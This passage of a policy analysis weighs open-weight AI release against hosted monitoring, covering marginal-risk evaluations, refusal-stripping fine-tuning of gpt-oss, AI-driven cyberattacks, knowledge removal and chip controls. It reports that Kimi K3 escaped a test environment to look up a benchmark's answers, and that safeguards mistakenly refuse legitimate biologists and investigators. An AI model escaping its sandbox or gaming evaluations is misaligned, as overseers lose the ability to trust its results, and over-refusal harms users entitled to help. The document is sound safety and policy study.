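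The amount of harm that monitoring prevents therefore depends partly on three quantities: the share of misuse the provider finds, the share of the harm still to come when it acts, and the share of that remaining harm that the ban stops. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a provider finds 60% of misuse, that half the harm is still to come, and that half of the remaining harm moves elsewhere. Monitoring then prevents 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%, of the harm.

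In the earlier example, where monitoring prevented 50% of the harm, publishing the weights added 40 units of harm and avoided a loss of 9. If monitoring prevents only 15%, the added harm falls to 12. The developer should still keep the weights private, but only by a small margin, since the added harm would equal the avoided loss at about 11%. Even fairly poor monitoring can therefore be worthwhile if the possible harm is large. Monitoring probably prevents somewhat more than 15%, because the calculation leaves out requests that the model refuses and people who never try because they expect to be caught. People who switch to a weaker model may also do less damage.

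### What monitoring costs honest users

Anyone who uses a hosted model has to trust the provider with what they type, and sometimes other companies they have never heard of. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. The requests included working passwords from major Chinese companies, and surveillance records that a user probably linked to the Chinese army had uploaded to track one person. Anthropic says that DeepSeek did much the same and exposed passwords for a Russian government database.

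A hospital could lose patients' records in the same way that the Chinese surveillance analyst lost data, and its staff would have no way to know which company received them. If the hospital downloaded Kimi's weights and ran them on its own machines, Moonshot would have no records to pass on.

The Moonshot case also shows how much a provider can learn by investigating misuse. Anthropic regards this as a benefit, writing that AI companies will gain knowledge of threats that even governments lack, and that researchers sometimes inadvertently disclose secrets that are useful for defence. It shares some of its findings with the authorities. It withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries in its biology cases because the people might not have meant any harm. Even so, a foreign ministry that uses Claude may not like an American company deciding which of the ministry's secrets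 are relevant to a threat.

#### Courts and foreign governments

Authorities can also demand a provider's records. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, a company under US jurisdiction may have to hand over data it controls even if the data is stored in another country. An American warrant may therefore cover a European customer's prompts stored in Frankfurt. The provider can challenge a demand, but the customer has to rely on the provider to do so.

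Private lawsuits can also force a provider to keep user records. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and others, an American judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI no longer had to keep new conversations under the order after that September. The order did not affect business customers with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI had not stored their conversations. A promise to delete records later protects a customer less than never storing them, since a court can intervene before the deletion date.

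#### Mistaken refusals

Honest users also lose time when safeguards block them by mistake, as Hugging Face did when hosted models refused to help it investigate a break-in. Biologists are especially likely to have this problem. Anthropic restricts a wide range of biology questions on Fable because it can no longer rule out that its best models would help somebody make a weapon. It admits that a classifier cannot allow all good uses and block all bad ones when both involve the same technical questions. The September report gives no figure for how many legitimate requests its safeguards refuse, so readers can see some of the benefits of monitoring but cannot weigh them against this drawback.

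Scientists in countries that Anthropic doesn't support can lose access to Claude even if their research is harmless. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It banned the two toxin researchers for breaking its rules on supported countries.

#### The providers' replies

Providers have tried to reduce the privacy risks of monitoring by storing less data and limiting who can read it. Anthropic, for example, uses zero-retention agreements and approved reviewers. These limits make misuse harder to investigate. Investigators had less to examine in the chikungunya platform's case because some of its traffic had come through a zero-retention service. The September report says that safe access to advanced biology requires at least the basic visibility that stored data provides,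 yet Anthropic dropped its 30-day storage rule that same month.

For biology, Anthropic prefers a trusted access programme, in which users show who they are and why they need the model before they get its full abilities. This should reduce mistaken refusals, and a provider that knows its customers may not need to examine their requests so closely. A university or hospital can usually provide such proof easily, but doing so would be much riskier for a dissident, because a government might later demand the list of users.

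## How much danger irreversible release adds

Monitoring a hosted model prevents little harm if attackers can do the same damage with tools they already have, so the case for keeping weights private depends on a release's marginal risk. Almost nobody had measured this until 2024. Developers and government institutes have since tested many open-weight models, mostly for hacking ability. Their results suggest that a single release usually adds little to what earlier open-weight models could do, but that the best open-weight models are quickly getting better at hacking.

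### The 2024 framework

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a method for judging marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises its six steps, which ask an analyst to:

1. specify the threat, such as criminals who use a model to break into hospital networks;
2. estimate the existing risk without open models;
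3. examine the existing defences;
4. give evidence of how much risk the release adds;
5. work out how hard it would be to defend against the added risk;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to earlier work on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little research to say how much risk open models added. They also found that researchers often disagreed because they had studied different steps. One researcher might show that a model answers dangerous questions, while another asks whether a search engine would have answered them just as well.

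The framework is more than two years old, and people have only partly followed it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. The best recent tests compare an open-weight model with other AI models, which covers some of the fourth step. They provide much less evidence about what a criminal could do without AI.

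### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to build the most dangerous version an attacker could make. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train such a model from scratch (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

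OpenAI's researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. Some of the training material asked it to find errors that another OpenAI model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find hidden text.

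The biology training worked to some extent. The altered model scored one point higher than o3, then one of OpenAI's best hosted models, on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. On outside tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about as well as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's R1. The altered model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

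The hacking training made almost no difference. In five simulated networks, every model failed every time unless the researchers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but the operators of a live system would probably notice.

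In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's internal threshold for concern, called "High", if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had placed o3 below that threshold. Its safety advisers concluded that the altered gpt-oss was also below it, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

This is still one of the most useful studies of marginal risk because it tested what an attacker could make from the model, not just the model as released. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models in the same way, so they probably underestimated those models and overestimated the risk that gpt-oss added. But their training dataset was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, so a better-prepared attacker might have made the model more capable. OpenAI was also evaluating its own product,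 and the open-weight models of 2026 are much stronger than those in the study.

### Government tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have done most of the public testing since then. In September 2025, CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best.

By the following summer the open-weight models were doing much harder tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In one, a model gets five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, the hardest of which usually need someone with at least ten years' experience. In the other, it tries to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones". AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20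 hours.

The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reports results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build a working attack from each of 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The Decoder pointed out that neither managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine.

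| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 0 | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Most serious attacks on 41 browser flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the American models but clearly ahead of GLM-5.2, which had come out only a month earlier. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found much the same. Kimi K3 could keep track of a long attack and recover from setbacks, whereas GLM-5.2 had solved none of the challenges in one set. Kimi K3 had no confirmed successes on a harder set.

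UK AISI and CAISI conclude from the one complete attack that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once somebody tells it to and gives it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route through it that was built in deliberately, so a real company should be harder to attack. But a criminal can look for companies defended almost as badly and try many of them.

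The comparison also doesn't account for the safeguards a criminal would face. The institutes tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, but the public can't use them that way. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Someone whom Anthropic or OpenAI would refuse or ban may therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a better hosted model. A release can add a lot to what that person can do, even when the model is well behind the best.

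OpenAI had tried to build a worst-case version of a model, but the government testers did not. AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

### How many months behind

Estimates of the lag vary widely, even for a single model. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that its V4 Pro was about two months behind the best American models. On AISI's short hacking tasks, it was five months behind. When CAISI (2026) tested it on hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, it was about eight months behind.

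Developers can choose which results to publish, whereas CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results. Some of those tests were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained its model on them.

CAISI's method borrows from exam research. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question, and then estimates an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every task. The chance that a model solves a task is:

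p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times V4 Pro's odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI measures the lag from the last time the best American models were at V4 Pro's level, which was when GPT-5 came out.

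| Source | What it compares | Lag behind the best hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 on a general index | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 tests of various abilities | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
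| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | About 8 months |

It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking through most of 2025, and its figure has since fallen. But Epoch AI's current estimate is slightly higher than an earlier one of three months, and *How far behind are open models?* found the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Open-weight models usually seem to be three to eight months behind, and the lower figures come mostly from public tests.

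A lead of a few months can mean a big difference in ability. AISI estimates the longest hacking tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated this length was doubling every 4.7 months for the best models. At that rate, a hosted model with a four-month lead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long, and one with a seven-month lead about 2.8 times as long. Newer models have improved faster.

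### Why a short lag cuts both ways

Supporters of open weights can use these results to argue that one more release does little harm. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which is better at hacking, 41 days later. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.2 private, attackers who wanted an open-weight model that good at hacking would have had to wait about six weeks. The earlier formula, with its invented values and monitoring that prevents half the harm, gives about 7 units of added harm for a 41-day wait. That is less than the 9 units of loss from cut-offs that publishing avoids, so Z.ai should have published.

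People who worry about irreversible release care more about a different delay, the time between when a dangerous ability first appears in a hosted model and when it appears in open weights, which nobody can withdraw. AISI calls this "preparation time" because defenders can use the hosted model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a similar model without safeguards.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, they would reach that level between August and November. Kimi K3 had not reached it in July, and AISI cautions that its estimate can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat such a jump. Still, a company that takes a year to repair its systems will probably finish in time only if open-weight models catch up more slowly than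 estimated.

Both arguments can be right. Z.ai's release and Moonshot's may each matter little alone, but together they leave a hospital with only a few months to prepare.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also warn that a series of releases could gradually make open-weight models dangerous, even if no single release is a clear step up. If each new model were 5% more capable than the last, no developer would seem to have added much, but capability would double after 15 releases. They therefore recommend assessing a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

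### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers had begun using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI agents search for and exploit weaknesses. Security teams had developed such programs to test their own defences. The attackers combined them with cheap open models or with hosted models accessed through illegal resellers.

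The frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. But the NCSC found that they exploited no new kinds of weakness and gave a typical attacker no new capability. They were also easy to detect, at least for now, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

The FBI followed on 5 December with a warning that AI-assisted campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI did not identify the attackers or the targeted agencies. Earlier that week, the American cyber agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

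These warnings are good evidence that AI is making attacks more common, but not of how much open weights contribute, since neither agency has published the share of attacks that used them. The NCSC mentions open models and resold access together. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) explains that the FBI's notice is mainly about ARTEX, an open-source hacking framework released in July (a framework directs a model but is not itself one), and that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

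The timing doesn't show what caused the rise that began in September either. ARTEX and the weights of Kimi K3 both came out in July, the best hosted models were also improving, and any of these could have contributed. Even if investigators found that an attacker had used Kimi K3, they would need to know whether it ran on the attacker's own machines or on a hosting company's, where somebody could have monitored it. They would also have to judge whether the attacker could have done the same thing with another model or tool.

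ARTEX is a rare example of a failed recall. GitHub removed the official copy on 8 October, more than a month after criminals had begun using the program, but ARTEX kept spreading. A later count found 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and security teams, and a small program like ARTEX is much easier to copy and run than Kimi K3.

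A tool can add harm by making an old attack cheaper. The NCSC's finding that attackers gained no new capability, which supporters of open weights could reasonably cite, doesn't rule this out. AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents on tasks that both models solved every time. At those prices, an attacker could try about 45 targets with V4 Pro for the cost of one with Opus. Tests that measure only what a model can do wouldn't show this difference in cost. The prices are for the developers' own hosted services, though, so the saving doesn't depend entirely on having the weights.

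Most victims could have protected themselves, but many organisations had neglected basic security for years without consequences. If cheap AI now lets someone find their mistakes within minutes, releasing a capable model still adds harm.

### Do defenders gain more in software?

The signatories of the July letter argued that broad access helps defenders keep up with attackers. There is some evidence that AI helps software defenders a lot. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, as saying that AI lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. In early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

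But a repair protects people only after they install it. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates. Organisations that already struggle to install updates will fall further behind when more arrive.

Updates can even help attackers. Firefox's developers publish the browser's code, and some security fixes are public before users receive them. Anyone who compares the code before and after a fix can work out what was wrong. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, requiring only one click from a victim. Giving Firefox's users the same model would not have helped them, because the flaw had already been found and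 they were waiting for the update.

David Chismon, also of the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because nobody can yet rely on AI to defend a network by itself. The agency has since become more worried. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC now advises organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install updates within hours.

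Evidence that AI helps defenders doesn't necessarily show that open weights help them. A large software company can use a hosted model months before an open-weight one catches up, and can often get special access for security work. Open weights help defenders whom a provider refuses or who can't send their data outside their organization, as Hugging Face found in July, but they also help attackers whom a provider would refuse. Defenders probably benefit more than attackers where updates install automatically, as in most browsers, but are more likely to lose where updates are slow or difficult, as with old hospital equipment.

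### Do defenders gain more in biology?

The evidence on biology comes from tests, most of which measure whether a model will answer dangerous questions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the best hosted models on biology and hacking, and that it refused none of the dangerous tasks. These results do not show that a novice could make a weapon using GLM-5.2.

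In August 2025, gpt-oss was below OpenAI's "High" level in biology, but that result gives little reassurance about the open-weight models of late 2026. OpenAI had decided in July 2025 to treat its hosted ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology. If open-weight models were as much as ten months behind, they would have reached a similar level by about May 2026. This is a rough guess, because OpenAI's decision was partly a precaution and most of the lag estimates are for other abilities.

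Broad access also helps defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity because, as Amodei argued, developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than repairing software. Giving every hospital the weights would do little to shorten that delay, and the researchers who design vaccines can usually get access to a hosted model.

Attackers face practical obstacles too, which may keep the danger low for some time. But the claim that openness favours defenders has much less support in biology than in software. Seven months of preparation would be enough for a well-run company to install its updates, but probably not for a country to develop a vaccine and give it to most people. A developer that finds a serious biological ability in its model therefore has a much stronger reason to keep the weights private than one that finds a modest improvement in hacking, even if a competitor seems likely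 to publish something similar soon.

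## Ways to combine local control with some oversight

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model could remove it before publishing the weights, or give the weights only to people it has checked. Governments could require tests before release, make cloud companies watch for misuse, or build controls into the chips that run the models. None of these measures can recall weights that strangers have already copied, so each works either before release or on the machines that run the model.

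### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The most thorough public test of removing knowledge before release is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The team, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text with most of the material on dangerous biology removed.

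Their filter had two stages. A program searched each document for words typical of papers on risky biology, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents had fewer than two of these words and went straight into the training data. A small AI classifier then screened the rest and removed any it flagged as risky. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the words, about 8.4% of the main training text.

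The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than guessing on one of the two biology tests. The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of this training, far more than safeguards added after training can. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid those safeguards, but it did not restore the missing biology knowledge.

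The attack took only 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, so a determined attacker could continue for much longer. O'Brien and colleagues admit this, but think good training material would be harder to get than computing time. The documents and tests they used had cost another team more than $200,000 to make, and covered fairly harmless biology. Dangerous material would probably take rarer expertise to produce.

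Filtering does not stop a model from using a paper that somebody gives it. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's processing of harmful subjects, did prevent this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied paper. The researchers note that someone who can find the right paper could also read it without the model. This holds for an expert, but less so for a novice who needs the paper explained.

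Filtering preserves local control because it gives nobody new power to watch or stop the people who run the model. Its main drawback is for honest users who need the missing knowledge, such as a vaccine laboratory that wants to work offline. People who worry about misuse can object that the experiments used small models and multiple-choice questions, which provide little evidence about whether a much larger model could help somebody make a weapon.

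### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried something similar with hacking, on a model about 400 times as large. It found that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, and traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises later in training. Moonshot removed both before the open release but kept ordinary programming tasks.

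The company then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. In its test, a model gets a program's source code, a short hint and the finished program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. The tasks use recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reported that the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%.

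This reduction is modest. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% of the same tasks. The new training would therefore have added about 57 percentage points, of which Moonshot then removed fewer than 10. K3.1 Pro is still a much better tool for an attacker than K3.

The cuts look more useful when K3.1 Pro is compared with a rival open-weight model. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of this test, and the cuts kept K3.1 Pro from beating that score. If DeepSeek's model is as good at hacking as Moonshot says, releasing K3.1 Pro added little to what attackers could already download.

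Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro is still behind hosted models that have been publicly available for at least three months. This standard covers only marginal risk, so the permitted level of capability rises whenever hosted models improve. It also doesn't account for people whom hosted providers would refuse or ban, and K3.1 Pro may still be a large step up for them.

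Weakening a model also takes some ability away from defenders. Baptista reports Moonshot's argument that open-weight models help organisations check their own software, including neglected old systems. A hospital that wants to do this gets the same weakened model as an attacker. Still, few developers have published a comparison like this one, and governments could reasonably ask others to do so.

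### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable parts

With filtering, a developer must choose between a model that has the dangerous knowledge and one that doesn't, unless it can afford to train both. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a way to get both from one training run. Amodei mentioned this work, by AE Studio and Anthropic, in July.

The method, called GRAM, adds a small block of weights to every layer of a model for each risky subject. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology block to predict the next word. But training sometimes freezes the general weights and updates only the block. Most of what the model learns about viruses therefore ends up in the block, and deleting the block removes that knowledge.

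The researchers began with children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own blocks. After they deleted the block for a topic such as aliens, the model did almost exactly as well on stories about that topic as a model that had never seen any. They then trained a model with 800 million weights on general text and four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting blocks worked nearly as well as filtering, and fine-tuning the model on malicious data did not easily restore the knowledge. A rival method that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model failed the fine-tuning test almost completely.

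GRAM may also handle poorly labeled data better than filtering does. When the researchers removed the subject labels from half of the training text, filtering missed much of the risky material, while GRAM still directed much of it into the right block. This could matter a lot in practice, because nobody can accurately label all the text in a dataset taken from the internet.

Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. They scored each stripped model by how much of its training an ordinary model of the same size needs to match it on virology text. A score of 0.5 means the stripped model does as well as an ordinary one halfway through training. By this measure, removal worked better as the models grew. However, the larger stripped models were still better at virology than the smaller ones, and this absolute ability is what matters to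 an attacker.

AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition* suggests removing the dangerous blocks before a developer publishes the weights. The developer could then offer the complete model as a hosted service to biologists it has checked. It could monitor those biologists and cut off their access, but it could not do this to anyone who runs the published version. A tax office would lose nothing, but a virology institute in Brazil would have to ask a foreign company for access to the part of the model it most needs.

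Supporters of open weights might also object to letting the developer decide which subjects to remove, since the same method could put a country's political history in a block and delete it. The question is theoretical for now, because Anthropic has not used GRAM in any product and is unsure whether it ever will. The researchers also still have to work out how to train such a model to follow instructions.

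### Mandatory tests for open and closed models

Removing knowledge is voluntary, and a developer in a hurry may skip it. The tests that Amodei proposes on Anthropic's website would be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Others who oppose a ban also want mandatory rules that apply to all developers. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) wants the United States to address the risks of Chinese models by putting them through the same mandatory tests as other models. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban "a terrible idea" but says that all developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

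Developers of open-weight models could accept the principle of equal treatment and still find that the law falls mostly on them. If tests showed that a hosted model was good at hacking, its provider could add a classifier and still release the model, while the developer of an open-weight model could only remove the ability or withhold the weights. A fair test of an open-weight model would also have to cover what people could turn it into by fine-tuning, as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss did, and that costs more.

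David Sacks objects to creating an agency for this, which he calls "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), he warned that models would wait in long queues for approval and that China would not impose the same limits on itself. The warning about queues is reasonable, since a three-month delay would be about as long as K3.1 Pro's lag behind the best hosted model. The point about China looks weaker since October, when Beijing proposed export controls on some of its own models.

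Governments can already test models without a law, as Britain and the United States did jointly with Kimi K3 in July. But TechInformed notes that the testers could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, which left them less certain about its overall ability. They also had no power to delay the release. In August, Constantin reports, K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, so good scores on such tests may not always reflect a model's ability.

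A testing law would let a regulator stop a release but not reverse one. It would work best on developers in the regulator's own country. The US government could bar American companies from hosting an untested model from a Chinese developer such as Moonshot, but Moonshot could still publish it for everyone else.

### Staged release and verified users

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that a developer should open a model only as far as the evidence shows to be safe. Most models could stay open to everybody. If a model crosses a danger threshold but is useful to science, the developer would allow only researchers whose credentials it has checked to download it. Others could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights.

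Özcan and colleagues take the idea from medicine. UK Biobank, for example, holds health data that only approved researchers can use, under security rules. AI safety institutes would set the thresholds with experts in fields such as biology, because companies now make very different decisions about similar models. In 2025, Anthropic applied extra protection to Claude Opus 4 because it might help with weapons. DeepSeek published an updated R1 with few restrictions, although it scored higher on some general tests. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that these tests may not match Anthropic's tests for weapons, so the comparison is better evidence of inconsistent standards than of equal danger.

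With verified downloads, one careless or dishonest recipient can publish the weights. Meta gave the first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted the files publicly about a week later. Health data can leak too, but leaked records do not give strangers a tool for attacking hospitals. A sandbox is safer because the weights never leave it, but it gives researchers no independence, since its operator can see their work and end it.

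Staged release might suit governments better than citizens. A ministry could easily prove its identity, get the weights and run them on its own machines. The developer would know who has copies and could refuse the next version to a ministry that broke the rules, but could not switch off the copy the ministry already had. Gladstein's dissident could not safely apply, and a hobbyist probably would not qualify. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier, so most of the world would never have access to them.

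*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, points out that people have made hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its refusals since OpenAI released it. OpenAI had tested the model carefully and expected this. The example supports the paper's case for deciding in stages, because after a public release all remaining decisions belong to other people.

### Closed weights on a customer's own machines

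A developer can also deliver a model to a customer without publishing it. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at three American nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos planned to move Venado to a classified network, where OpenAI could not see what the scientists asked.

This gives the laboratory privacy and a stronger model than it could have downloaded. It also gives safety advocates much of what they want, because OpenAI knows who has the weights and the laboratory already guards more dangerous secrets. But Los Alamos belongs to the government that regulates OpenAI, so the laboratory has little reason to fear an American export order. A foreign ministry would need Washington to permit, or at least tolerate, the transfer of the weights.

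A licence that can lapse would also leave the ministry exposed, since Washington could order the vendor not to renew it. A ministry that wants protection against another June 2026 should therefore ask for a model that works without renewal, but a vendor worried about theft will resist that term.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, describes hardware that could reduce the vendor's worry about copying. The model runs inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps even the machine's owner from copying the weights. Both the customer's data and the vendor's weights stay on the machine. Researchers have built such systems for small models. Large models are harder because most enclaves run on ordinary processors, and graphics chips were on average 12 times as fast in one set of tests.

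Supporters of open weights would still object that the customer cannot examine or freely change the model, and that a vendor supplying a secret model to one ministry can charge whatever the ministry will pay.

### Monitoring by the host country or its cloud companies

When the developer of an open-weight model can't monitor its use, the company renting out the machines it runs on sometimes can. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse, and favors relying on them over export controls. This approach suits the largest models, since few people own machines that can run them.

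A cloud company that runs the model as a service can check requests and close accounts. A company that only rents out machines may know that a customer is using a lot of computing power but not what for. A law requiring it to inspect what customers run would also expose the private data of companies that rent machines specifically to keep that data private.

This kind of oversight has a clear advantage for a government over a foreign provider's, because the people who monitor use and the people who can end access both answer to the government's own courts. Finland could monitor Kimi K3.1 Pro in Finnish data centres without Moonshot or Anthropic seeing the requests. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, wants poorer countries to have their own institutions for testing models and checking records. He also suggests subsidising access to monitored clouds, reasoning that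 fewer people will look for an unmonitored cloud if a monitored one is cheap.

However, many countries have no large cloud data centres to monitor. Gomes cites a 2024 study which found that only 39 countries had large commercial public cloud data centres, and that 30 of those countries offered AI chips in them. China and the United States together had nearly as many of these sites as all other countries combined. A country without its own would have to rely on a foreign cloud company, and could lose both the records and its access in a dispute.

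Safety advocates would object that host-country monitoring misses criminals who run models on their own machines. Privacy advocates would object that a government that monitors every local cloud can find dissidents as well as criminals. Host-country monitoring shifts oversight from an American company to the user's own government, which is an improvement only for people who trust their government more.

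### Controls in the chips

Gomes's main proposal is to control chips instead of weights. He argues that weights are easy to copy, whereas advanced chips are physical objects that very few companies can design or make. He thinks that restricting weights without offering an alternative pushes people towards smuggled chips, offshore providers and other options that nobody can monitor.

The proposal depends on attestation. A chip with this feature can produce a signed statement about what it is and what it has run, which others can verify without seeing the user's data. For example, it might prove that a training run used less than a certain amount of computing power. A design called FlexHEG would add a second processor in a tamper-proof case that could also enforce rules. Gomes suggests starting with three:

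- Chips would keep a signed record of every large training run.
- The most capable models would run only on registered installations, to prevent unauthorised copies.
- Chips would report their status at regular intervals, and those that failed to do so would lose some of their abilities.

The rule about registered installations would greatly change what open weights mean. Anyone could still download K3.1 Pro, and no one could revoke their copy, but they would need a registered chip to run it.

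Many details are unsettled, and the secure parts exist mostly as prototypes. Chips already in use would stay outside the system for years, and criminals could buy those. Smuggling would also continue. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. Huawei's chips can already run K3.1 Pro, so a scheme without China would have a large gap in its coverage.

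#### Whether this returns the off-switch to foreign hands

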